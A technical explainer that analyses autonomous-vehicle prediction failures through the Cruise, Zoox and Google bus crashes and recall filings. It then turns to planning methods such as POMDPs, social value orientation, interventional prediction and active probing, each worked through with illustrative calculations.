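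## Cruise 2022 and Zoox 2025: evasive action against a manoeuvre that never came

Cruise and Zoox have each reported in a recall filing that one of their robotaxis crashed after wrongly forecasting another car's movement. A *recall filing* is a manufacturer's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about a safety defect in its product, including a defect in software. In these filings, both companies state what their software predicted the other driver would do.

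In San Francisco and Las Vegas, each robotaxi took evasive action against a manoeuvre that the other driver never made, and that action led to a collision. In the earlier motorway example, by contrast, braking was a minor inconvenience and always prevented a collision, so it made sense to brake for even a 3% chance of a cut-in.

### A left turn in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi was driving east on Geary Boulevard with three passengers in the back and nobody at the wheel. Cruise described the events in a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), available in the AI Incident Database as *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022). The robotaxi moved into the left-turn lane, signalled and began to turn into Spruce Street on a green light. The turn was *unprotected*, which means that oncoming traffic also had a green light and the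 robotaxi had to find a gap. An oncoming Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, using the kerbside lane, which is for buses and right turns.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right into Spruce Street at the same time as the robotaxi, directly across its path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The robotaxi stopped partway through its turn, with its rear still in the junction. The Prius went straight on and struck the robotaxi's right rear.

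Paramedics took one of the robotaxi's passengers to hospital with injuries that were not life-threatening, according to *Cruise passenger was taken to hospital following self-driving crash* (2022). They treated the driver and a passenger of the Prius at the scene.

Cruise's two accounts differ in ways that matter for judging the forecast. In the DMV report, the Prius drove straight on from the turn lane, and there is no mention of a forecast or of hard braking. In the recall filing, the Prius "suddenly moved out of the right-turn lane" after the robotaxi had braked. If the Prius was going straight all along, its movement looked sudden only because of the forecast. If it did swerve, its driver may have been trying to get around the robotaxi, which had just stopped in the junction. The robotaxi's braking would then have helped to cause the movement that its software failed to predict.

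### Stopping or continuing

Cruise argued that its software faced two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision. A small calculation can show when that argument holds. Assume that the robotaxi can only stop or continue, and that a frontal crash has a severity of 10 and an impact on the rear side has a severity of 4. These values are illustrative and don't come from Cruise.

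| | Prius turns right | Prius goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi stops | 0 | 4 |
| Robotaxi continues | 10 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the Prius turns, stopping has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − p), and continuing has an expected loss of 10 × p. The two are equal when p is 4/14, or about 29%, so the robotaxi should stop if p is higher than that.

If a well-calibrated forecast gives the turn a 60% chance, the average harm is 1.6 from stopping and 6 from continuing. Stopping is clearly the better choice, even though it ends in a collision four times in ten. The crash on Geary Boulevard therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecast or the decision was bad. But if the true probability of the turn is 10%, the average harm is 3.6 from stopping and only 1 from continuing, so Cruise's defence depends on how good its forecast was.

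The threshold is much higher here than the 2% in the motorway example because stopping can itself cause a crash. It also depends on how much worse the frontal crash would be. The threshold would be 50% if both crashes were equally bad, and 9% if the frontal crash had a severity of 40.

A real planner has more than two options. It might have the car speed up to clear the junction or stop where its rear is out of the way. Cruise stated that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, so at least one better option probably existed. Planners that hedge between modes are designed to search for such paths.

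The robotaxi could also have waited before starting the turn. Suppose the time lost by waiting counts as a loss of 0.1. Once the robotaxi is in the Prius's way, even its better choice has an expected loss above 0.1 for any p between 1% and 97.5%, so waiting is better unless the software is nearly certain what the Prius will do. This holds only if the two vehicles are on course to meet, since a robotaxi that waited for every distant car would rarely get to turn. Cruise didn't publish how far away the Prius was when the turn began.

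### What the speed of the Prius indicated

According to Cruise, the position of the Prius in the right-turn lane "reasonably indicated" that it would turn right. Its speed was evidence against that. A car might take a tight right turn at about 15 mph. Slowing from 40 mph (17.9 m/s) to 15 mph (6.7 m/s) with firm braking of 4 m/s² takes

(17.9² − 6.7²) / (2 × 4) ≈ 34 metres.

A car still doing 40 mph with less than 34 metres to go is therefore unlikely to turn. It would have to brake harder than most drivers like to, or take the corner much faster. Tyre grip allows little extra speed. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, a car at 15 mph already has a sideways acceleration of 4.5 m/s². At 40 mph it would need 32 m/s², several times what ordinary tyres can provide.

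Bayes' rule, which the lane-change filter of Kılınç and colleagues also uses, can combine the evidence from the lane and the speed. Suppose that 90% of vehicles in this lane turn right, and that 30 metres before the corner, 1% of those about to turn are still doing 40 mph, compared with 30% of those going straight on. Seeing a car at that speed divides the odds of a turn by 30, from 9:1 to 0.3:1, which is a probability of about 23%. That is below the 29% threshold, so the robotaxi should continue.

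The result depends heavily on how many drivers obey the lane markings. If 98% of the vehicles in the lane turn right, the same speed leaves a 62% probability of a right turn, and the robotaxi should stop. A company with a large fleet can measure that share at each junction. It should also consider that a driver going 15 mph over the speed limit may be more willing than most to ignore a lane marking.

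A predictor can use speed in this way only if going straight is one of its modes. ControlMTR might lack that mode because it places intention points only on legal routes, and no evidence could then raise the probability of going straight above zero. In its filing, Cruise reported only the predicted right turn, without a probability, so its predictor could have either lacked a mode for going straight or given that mode the wrong probability.

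Whether the forecast was reasonable also depends on when the robotaxi braked. If it braked three seconds before the impact, a Prius travelling at 40 mph was still more than 50 metres away and had room to slow down for the turn. If it braked one second before, the Prius's speed had already made the turn very unlikely. The filing gives neither the time nor the distance, so nobody outside Cruise can say whether the forecast was reasonable when the software acted on it.

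### A car at a driveway in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, crashed in Las Vegas. The fullest description is in Zoox's crash report to NHTSA, which the tracking site Platform Aeronaut has reproduced as *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The robotaxi was driving east in the right-hand lane when a passenger car on its right appeared to be starting a left turn across the eastbound lanes to head west. The software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right to pass behind it. Instead, the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi through. The robotaxi braked hard, but its front struck the left front of the car.

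Steering right would have been a good response if the car had kept moving, but it took the robotaxi towards where the car had stopped. If the robotaxi had braked in its own lane instead, it might have passed in front of the stationary car without touching it.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would proceed into the robotaxi's lane. The report describes a vehicle that edges out of a driveway and then stops while the robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 mph. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

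Zoox's public account was different. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes a company statement that the passenger car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. The crash report mentions an "abrupt stop". NHTSA adopted the slower version in *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), which describes a vehicle that "slowly approaches perpendicularly and stops". The versions may be compatible, because the filing describes a type of situation and the statement describes one event. A car can also creep forward, speed up briefly and stop.

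The difference affects how reasonable the forecast was. At 6 m/s (13 mph), a car needs about 6 metres to stop with ordinary braking of 3 m/s². If it is still moving at that speed 3 metres from the robotaxi's lane, it will probably enter the lane, and a confident forecast is justified. A car creeping at 1 m/s can stop in less than 20 centimetres, so its driver can decide at the last moment, and its movement is weak evidence of what will happen next. The speed of the Prius in San Francisco should therefore have made a predictor more certain than the speed of a creeping car would.

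Zoox's phrase describes an overconfident forecast, but one crash can't establish overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated 95% forecast is wrong one time in twenty. To show that its forecasts were too confident, Zoox would have to compare them with how often creeping cars did pull out. Zoox said it used simulation and analysis to find the cause, but it didn't publish such a comparison or the probability its software had assigned.

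### Why the fault appeared only above 40 mph

Two days after the crash, Zoox concluded that the condition would occur only above 40 mph. A possible reason is that braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The distances in the table are for hard braking at 6 m/s² and exclude the delay before the brakes act.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time to cover that distance without braking |
|---|---|---|
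| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | about 10 m | 0.9 s |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | about 34 m | 1.7 s |

A robotaxi at 25 mph can wait until a creeping car is 10 metres away and still stop in time. At 45 mph it has to choose what to do at 34 metres, when the other driver may not have decided yet. The forecast could be equally wrong at both speeds, but at 25 mph the vehicle has time to correct it. Zoox's wording could also mean that the predictor itself became too confident when the robotaxi was travelling fast.

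A slightly earlier response might have prevented the collision. The crash report lists a speed of 11 mph, presumably close to the speed at contact, since the recall concerns vehicles travelling much faster. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 11 mph needs another 2 metres to stop, and a vehicle travelling at 45 mph covers that distance in a tenth of a second.

### Crashes caused by needless braking

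Other recalls by Cruise and Zoox also suggest that caution based on a wrong forecast can do harm. Zoox's chronology for a recall it decided on in March 2025 describes two crashes from April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up to overtake ran into the back of the vehicle. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached fast from behind. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

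NHTSA examined the same problem at Cruise on a larger scale. Its *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation of about 20 months, covers 7,632 instances of hard braking by Cruise's software. The agency determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. That is about one crash for every 760 instances, but the ratio doesn't measure the danger of needless braking, because the agency counted all braking above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate. Cruise recalled the software in August 2024 and listed wrong forecasts of road users following closely behind as one possible cause, along with poor sensor precision at close range and mistaken reactions to hazards ahead.

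These crashes change the motorway calculation. Braking there had a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 50, so the threshold for braking was 2%. If another vehicle is following closely, and hard braking has a 5% chance of causing a rear-end collision with a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for braking rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold rises to 4%. A planner therefore needs to forecast the traffic behind it as well as the car it must avoid. Gentle early braking is usually better because it gives the driver behind time to respond.

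### Fault and the remedies

Cruise said the San Francisco police report named the Prius as the "party at most fault" because it was travelling too fast in a right-turn lane. The police issued no citations. Cruise added that its own vehicle had taken the less risky course. But NHTSA found that Cruise's software could "incorrectly predict" another vehicle's path or be "insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*).

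The police and NHTSA can both be right, because the police considered which driver broke the rules, while a recall concerns whether a product creates an unreasonable risk. A robotaxi in San Francisco will meet more drivers who speed in the wrong lane. NHTSA's wording also covers two different faults. The software might forecast the right turn reasonably but react too slowly once the Prius kept going straight, or it might make a poor forecast that no reaction could make up for. NHTSA did not say publicly which fault occurred.

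By Zoox's own account of the Las Vegas crash, the other driver stopped and yielded, which leaves little to blame on that driver. Zoox stated in its recall filing of 1 May 2025 that there were no injuries, but it updated its crash report in June because the driver had since claimed injuries to the neck, back and left wrist.

Both companies first kept their vehicles away from the dangerous situation and then changed the software. Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrank its operating area. It released an update on 6 July, 33 days after the crash, and then gradually allowed the turns again. Zoox paused all driverless operation on the day of the crash, resumed it two days later in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph, and finished updating its vehicles on 17 April, nine days after the crash.

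Cruise said its update improved "predictive performance" and that the new software would have avoided the collision. Zoox said only that its update addressed the issues. Neither company published results that would let outsiders check its fix. A later Waymo recall shows why such results matter. Waymo reported that on 17 November 2025 it finished a software update meant to stop its vehicles from passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was finished.

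### Recall filings as evidence

Recall filings are the best public evidence of forecast failures on real roads. They are formal statements to a regulator that give the software version and the number of vehicles, and companies have reasons not to admit faults they could deny. Cruise filed another recall for a forecast failure in 2023, over an articulated bus, and Waymo filed one in 2024, over a towed pickup.

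Manufacturers write these recall reports, however. A manufacturer files one after it determines that its product has a safety defect (NHTSA, *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls*, 2026), so a forecast error that nobody considers a defect produces no filing. The agency's chart of ADS recalls from 2022 to 2025 names only Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox. A company that files often may drive more or be quicker to report.

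Companies and NHTSA can negotiate over whether a fault counts as a defect. Cruise presented its 2022 filing as voluntary, while NHTSA told reporters that the law required it. According to the attached *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) from Cruise, NHTSA had suggested the filing, and Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". NHTSA had no defect investigation open at the company that July. Carrier Management (2022) reported only a special crash investigation, one of 45 that NHTSA had opened since 2016 into crashes involving suspected automated or driver-assistance systems. Zoox argued for months that the two motorcycle crashes revealed no defect, then filed "in light of NHTSA's position". In all these cases, the company had changed its software before it filed.

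In its filing, Cruise reported one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. One event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% interval from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million.

A larger problem is that most of those turns did not involve the conditions that exposed the fault. Suppose one turn in 10,000 involves an oncoming car speeding in the right-turn lane. Cruise's vehicles would have met about 12 such cars and collided with one of them. The software may also have made the same wrong forecast at other times when the timing was harmless, and a count of collisions omits those errors.

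Investigators could answer most of these questions from the companies' logs. They would need the forecast modes and their probabilities at each moment before the crash, the positions and speeds of both vehicles, and the alternatives the planner rejected. Neither company has published such a log. A reader of Cruise's DMV report alone wouldn't know that there had been a forecast error.

### California's disengagement reports

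California used to collect *disengagement reports*, in which companies testing automated vehicles listed the occasions when a driver took over or the system gave up control. These could include cases where the system wrongly forecast another road user's behaviour and a safety driver took over before a crash. Recall filings would usually leave such cases out.

Their weakness is that a takeover hides what the software would have done. If a safety driver brakes because the vehicle seems not to have noticed a merging car, nobody sees whether the software would have braked half a second later. The company has to simulate that, using its own model of how the other driver would have behaved. Each company also decides how to describe the cause, so one may blame prediction for an event that another would blame on planning. Cautious test drivers also take over more often than relaxed ones. Comparing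 companies by such counts is therefore unreliable.

California's rules changed on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists reports on collisions, braking events, distance driven, system failures and immobilised vehicles, but no separate disengagement report. The braking reports could capture some of the needless stops that follow a wrong forecast, but they apply only to testing. If a wrong forecast makes a deployed robotaxi brake hard without a collision or breakdown, the event fits none of the categories listed for commercial deployment.

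### Recalls in 2026

Most ADS recalls filed in 2026 concern the road or its surroundings more than the intentions of other drivers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an encounter with a flooded road, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones. Waymo issued two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that may fail to detect heavy smoke.

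Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 test vehicles with safety drivers, describes the closest case to a forecast failure. Avride reported that its software could merge or veer into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there, sometimes while steering abruptly in response to a developing conflict. It gave the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Zoox used a similar phrase, but Avride was describing confidence in its own vehicle's manoeuvre, and did not state what the software expected the other vehicle to do.

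NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, provides an account of the problem behind this recall that Avride did not write. It describes videos of 16 crashes. Some showed Avride vehicles changing lanes directly into other vehicles, and others showed them failing to slow for vehicles entering the lane ahead. The agency suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Its account is more independent than Avride's but explains the cause no better, because videos show how a vehicle moved, not what it forecast. Avride's remedy blocks a lane change when the software identifies a potential conflict, so it works only if the software's forecast includes that conflict.

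## The Google car and the bus, 2016: expecting another driver to yield

In 2016, a Google test car moved into the path of a bus because its software wrongly predicted that the bus would slow down and let it in. Unlike Cruise's and Zoox's robotaxis, which took evasive action against manoeuvres that never came, the Google car relied on one. Yielding is harder to forecast than a turn because it depends partly on what the car does, so the planner's own choice changes the probability that the driver will yield.

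### Sandbags on El Camino Real

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus SUV from Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was about to turn right off El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The right-hand lane there is wide enough for two lines of traffic. A few weeks earlier, Google had begun teaching its cars to keep close to the kerb before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that traffic going straight could pass on the left.

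Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the project's monthly report, describes the collision. The car stopped because sandbags near a storm drain were in its way. After some vehicles passed, it began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was coming up on its left at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus, but its software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was in front. The car's left front fender struck the side of the bus.

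The test driver at the wheel was watching the bus in the mirror but, like the software, expected it to slow or stop, and so didn't intervene. A safety driver who makes the same wrong forecast as the software can't catch the error.

Nobody was hurt. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that the impact flattened one of the car's tyres and tore off a radar unit, and that the bus needed $2,000 to $3,000 in repairs. The transit agency concluded from the bus's cameras that its driver was not responsible. Google accepted part of the blame for the first time in several years of testing on public roads.

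The footage also shows that the gap between the bus and the SUV ahead of it was not much more than a car's length, so the Lexus could fit in only if the bus slowed down. At 15 mph, a bus covers 6.7 metres a second. With braking of 1.5 m/s², gentle enough for standing passengers, it needs about 15 metres to stop. The Lexus was covering less than a metre a second. By the time the bus driver could clearly see it moving, there may have been little room left to respond.

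The car had more options than the robotaxis in San Francisco and Las Vegas. At 2 mph it could stop within about 15 centimetres once the brakes acted, so it could have edged out, stayed clear of the bus's path and waited for the bus to slow. Chris Urmson, who led the project, described an error in forecasting rather than perception. He said that the car had seen and tracked the bus, but "we thought the bus was going to slow down" (DW, *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, 2016).

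Google replayed the crash and thousands of variations in its simulator, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the mixture formula, this change lowers P(yields) for those vehicles. Google didn't publish the old or new probability, or say whether its cars would now wait for a bus to start slowing before they moved.

Opinions differed on how much the crash mattered. A spokeswoman for the transit agency told The Mercury News (*Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters*, 2016) that a bus "doesn't stop in an instant". A consumer advocate took the crash as evidence that the cars couldn't handle everyday driving. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, said it was bound to happen eventually and hadn't changed his view of the technology.

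### Who responds to whom

Google also thought the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. If so, the driver would have seen no reason to slow down, and both the driver and the software would have misjudged what the other was going to do. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* uses the term *reciprocal interaction* for encounters in which both vehicles influence and respond to each other. Its examples are highway merging and negotiation at intersections, where drivers communicate by how they move as well as by signalling or honking.

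If 5% of bus drivers would slow down for a car standing at the kerb, and 40% for one that indicated and edged out in good time, the car's influence is the difference, 35 percentage points. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) estimates this influence by forecasting the other vehicle's behaviour as if the automated vehicle weren't there, then attributing any change to the automated vehicle. The paper describes this as an approximation, since the other driver may be braking for a car three places ahead.

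Researchers can't observe the same moment on a real road both with and without the automated vehicle, but they can in simulation. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses simulated traffic to train separate forecasts for the two situations. The forecasts therefore depend on how realistically the simulated drivers respond.

### A belief that changes as the bus approaches

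The Google car apparently predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. A planner can instead estimate the probability that the bus driver is yielding, called a *belief*, and update it as the bus approaches.

Suppose the belief starts at 0.7 and the bus doesn't slow during the next half-second. A driver who means to yield fails to slow in that time with probability 0.2, because some people brake late. For a driver who doesn't mean to yield, the probability is 0.9. Bayes' rule gives

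P(yielding | no slowing) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34.

If the bus goes another half-second without slowing, the belief that it will yield falls to 0.10. If that belief had started at 0.3, as it might for a bus after Google's change, a single observation would have lowered it to 0.09. Observation also corrects the worse starting value, but takes about half a second longer.

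The standard framework for planning with such beliefs is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of

- the possible states, here the positions and speeds of both vehicles and the bus driver's intention,
- the actions open to the ego vehicle,
- the probability of each next state after each action,
- the probability of each observation in each state, and
- a penalty for each outcome.

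The process is partially observable because the sensors detect positions but not intentions. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief. Unlike a simpler planner, a POMDP planner accounts for what it will learn later.

In a simple example, a collision has a penalty of 50, letting the bus go first has a penalty of 1, and each half-second of watching has a penalty of 0.1. Pulling out is safe if the bus driver is yielding and causes a collision otherwise. If the estimated probability that the driver is yielding is 0.7, pulling out at once has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 50 = 15. The alternative has a penalty of only 1, so a planner that compares only these two options lets the bus go first.

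A third option is to watch for up to two half-seconds and pull out only if the bus slows in both. After one slowing the belief is 95%, which isn't enough, because pulling out would still cost about 2.5. After two it is 99.3%, and pulling out costs 0.33. The bus slows twice in about 45% of cases, and in the others the car gives up and lets it pass. The whole plan has an expected penalty of 0.86, made up of 0.15 for collisions, 0.55 for giving up and 0.16 for watching. That is only slightly better than waiting. In dense traffic, where giving up may mean a long wait with a penalty of 5, the same plan costs about 3.1. (These figures treat successive observations as independent, which flatters them, as it does in the lane-change filter of Kılınç and colleagues.)

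The difficulty is computation, because with five actions and four possible observations every half-second, a four-second plan has 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible sequences. Practical planners such as DESPOT sample a small fraction of these. The section on simulation covers DESPOT's test results.

How informative another driver's behaviour is depends on what the ego vehicle is doing. A driver who would willingly let a car in has no reason to brake for one standing still at the kerb. The probability of not slowing is then 0.9 for both kinds of driver, and the belief stays at 0.7 however long the observation lasts. The bus's speed becomes informative only when the car shows that it is about to move.

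### Selfish and considerate drivers

An estimate of how likely another driver is to yield doesn't explain why some drivers yield, so engineers have to set its starting value separately for each kind of situation. Game-theoretic models instead derive yielding from what each driver wants.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took a measure from social psychology called *social value orientation* (SVO), which describes how a person weighs other people's rewards against their own. They express it as an angle φ:

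utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0° the driver is individualistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45° the driver is what psychologists call prosocial and weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. In laboratory studies about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic, so predictions based on pure selfishness will be wrong for many drivers.

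Suppose that yielding lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging car's by 2, while carrying on changes neither. Yielding then has a utility of −cos φ + 2 sin φ, which is positive for any angle above about 27°, so a prosocial driver yields and an egoistic one doesn't. For a bus driver with a full load of passengers and a timetable, yielding might lower the reward by 3, and the angle would have to exceed 56°. A bus driver as considerate as the prosocial car driver would then carry on. In such a model, Google's correction should change the bus driver's rewards rather than the angle.

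Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from recorded driving by searching for rewards that would make the drivers' choices sensible. To estimate a driver's angle, their system computes the path the driver should take at each candidate angle, compares it with what the driver does, and assigns higher probability to the angles that match more closely.

Each driver's best choice depends on the other's, so the system looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own plan. A simpler method is to have one driver move first and the other respond. That suits a four-way stop, but in a merge it is often unclear who moves first.

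The researchers tested the forecasts on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101, against a baseline that treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Most of the improvement over this baseline came from fitting an individual angle. The game with egoistic drivers reduced the mean squared position error by only 5%, while giving each interaction its best fixed angle reduced it by 18%. Letting the estimated angle change during the merge reduced it by 25%. Because these errors are squared, the 25% reduction means the typical error in metres fell by about 13%.

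The angle probably doesn't measure a driver's character, though. In an example from Schwarting and colleagues, the driver in the target lane looks egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five seconds when a gap opens, and egoistic again once the other car has merged. People don't change their values that fast. Because the angle can change from moment to moment, it may also reflect factors that the reward function leaves out, such as inattention or a queue ahead. It can still improve a forecast a second or two ahead.

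The estimate also comes late. In a simulated merge with a driver set to 80°, it stayed inaccurate until the ego vehicle neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other, then quickly approached the true value. Before the cars interacted, either kind of driver would have behaved in much the same way. The Google car faced the same problem because it had to decide whether to pull out before the bus driver had any reason to respond.

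An equilibrium also describes the crash itself poorly. In a Nash equilibrium, every driver correctly predicts what the others will do, but on El Camino Real the car's software predicted that the bus would yield, and the bus driver, if Google was right, expected the car to stay put. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* models a merge in a way that allows for such mistakes. The joining driver doesn't know whether the driver on the main road is paying attention or what that driver intends. The model calculates the payoff of each action for every combination of attention and intention, then weights it by the probability of that combination.

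Researchers have nonetheless applied SVO to other settings. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) uses it for motorway merging, and *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists applications to roundabouts, junctions without signals and encounters with pedestrians.

### When the forecast assumes that others know the plan

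In ego-conditioned prediction, a learned predictor takes the automated vehicle's own plan as an extra input. This lets it represent interaction between the vehicle and other drivers without a theory of what those drivers want. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

Recordings of human driving show how often other drivers made room when someone pulled out, which is slightly different from how likely a driver is to make room if the automated car pulls out. Imagine 100 recordings in which a human driver wants to merge in front of another car. The other driver slows early to make room in 50 of them and doesn't in the other 50. The merging drivers watch for this, so they pull out in 45 of the first group and only one of the second. The other driver therefore made room in 45 of the 46 recordings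 in which somebody pulled out, or about 98%.

A predictor trained on these recordings learns that 98% of drivers make room for a car that pulls out. That figure is correct for the recordings, in which the human drivers pulled out because the other car was slowing. If an ADS commits to pulling out whether or not the other car slows, and the other drivers decide what to do before they see it move, only 50% will make room.

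Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, analysed this error with the theory of causality, which distinguishes seeing an action from carrying it out. A *conditional* forecast treats the ego vehicle's plan as something the predictor has observed. An *interventional* forecast treats it as something imposed from outside, written do(plan). Let h be the state of the human's car and r that of the robot car at each time step t. In a simple model where each car responds to the step before, the two forecasts are

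p(human path | plan) ∝ Π p(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) × p(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

p(human path | do(plan)) = Π p(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

The second factor in the first line is the probability that a human in the robot car would have driven the planned path, given what the other car was doing. It raises the predicted probability that the other car will take a path that suits the plan. Few people accelerate hard towards a crossing unless the other car is already giving way, so the predictor infers from an aggressive plan that the other car is giving way, as if its driver knew the plan in advance.

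Tang and colleagues simulated two cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human's car was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. Simulated human drivers gave priority to whichever car was due to arrive sooner, which at first was the human's. The robot car then accelerated at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers simulated how the human would actually respond to the robot car's plan, the human sometimes didn't yield and usually braked much later than forecast, and the cars collided in some runs.

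This is because, without the simulation's random variation, the robot car becomes the one due to arrive first only after about a second. By then the human's car is about 7 metres from the crossing and moving at roughly 8.5 m/s, so it must brake at about 5 m/s² to stop there. A driver who knew the plan would have started braking a second earlier.

Tang and colleagues then looked for the same fault in a real predictor, Trajectron++, on the nuScenes dataset. Their test relies on the fact that what the ego vehicle does between two and six seconds from now can't affect another car in the first two seconds. They divided the ego vehicle's future into three two-second segments and measured how much each one improved the forecast for the first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a piece of information over every combination of the other pieces.

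Each of the two later segments contributed about a third as much as the first, when they should have contributed nothing. The predictor summarized the entire ego path and used that summary to choose among possible futures, so information leaked backwards in time. Blocking that route reduced the later contributions to almost zero.

The leak improves scores on ordinary benchmarks. Knowing the ego vehicle's future improved the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, from 1.86 to 1.61. Without the leak, it improved only to 1.77, so nearly two-thirds of the gain came from information that no real driver has. The minADE wouldn't have exposed the fault, because it was 1.61 metres either way. The leak's average effect on position was small, on the order of a centimetre, because most recorded traffic involves little negotiation. The researchers didn't measure how many unsafe manoeuvres it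 would cause on the road.

A predictor that simulates all vehicles step by step can avoid the leak by design. In *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020), the other vehicles respond only to the visible effect of the ego vehicle's last action, not to its next planned action. Waymo's MotionLM can work similarly when it holds the ego vehicle to a plan, because each car's next movement depends only on what has already happened. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts another step-by-step model, SMART, to take an ego plan without retraining, and notes that most existing predictors still ignore the plan.

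A prediction model must respect the order of events, but a step-by-step model that does so can still mistake a common cause, such as a red light, for the ego vehicle's influence. A planner may also propose a maneuver that no recorded driver tried, and Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector for such plans. Without one, a planner that searches for the lowest expected penalty will tend to find plans for which the forecasts are too optimistic.

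### Small movements that reveal intention

If a driver shows their intention only in response to the automated vehicle, the vehicle can use *active probing*, which means moving to prompt that response. For example, it might drift slightly towards the lane line to test whether a gap opens.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) scores a possible movement by how much uncertainty it should remove, measured by entropy. It considers three intentions, aggressive, neutral and cooperative, each with several ways of carrying it out. The bus example can show the principle with two. A belief of 0.7 that the bus will yield has an entropy of 0.88 bits, where 1 bit is complete uncertainty between two options and 0 is certainty. If the car stays at the kerb, the entropy stays at 0.88. If the car edges out,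 the belief rises to 0.95 when the bus slows and falls to 0.34 when it doesn't, and the expected entropy falls to 0.55.

Their planner also tries to influence the other driver. A second term in its objective favours motion that the researchers associate with safe, cooperative driving. At a junction without priority, for instance, a small advance can signal that the ego vehicle plans to go first. To limit the danger, the planner simulates 100 futures for each way the other driver might behave and averages the penalties of the worst five. It allows a movement only if that average stays below a fixed limit.

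The researchers ran 500 simulations per planner in each of two scenarios, a lane merge and a four-way junction without signals. They randomised the starting positions and speeds, with the ego vehicle at 7 to 10 m/s in the merges and the surrounding traffic at 8 to 12 m/s. A run counted as a success if the ego vehicle completed the manoeuvre safely.

| Planner | Merges completed | Time to merge | Crossings completed | Time to cross |
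|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-IH, an earlier probing planner | 82% | 6.8 s | 78% | 8.0 s |
| CC-MPC, risk-aware without probing | 87% | 4.7 s | 84% | 5.8 s |
| AP-MP, probing with multimodal forecasts | 92% | 5.3 s | 88% | 6.8 s |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.0 s | 94% | 4.1 s |

The new planner was faster and succeeded more often, but the table doesn't show how much probing contributed. The earlier probing planner did worse than the one that doesn't probe. The new planner also kept smaller gaps in the merges, averaging 7.6 metres against 8.1 to 9.8 for the others. At its average speed, it travels 7.6 metres in less than a second. Chakravarty and colleagues regard the smaller gaps as deliberate and safe, because the limit on the worst outcomes still applies.

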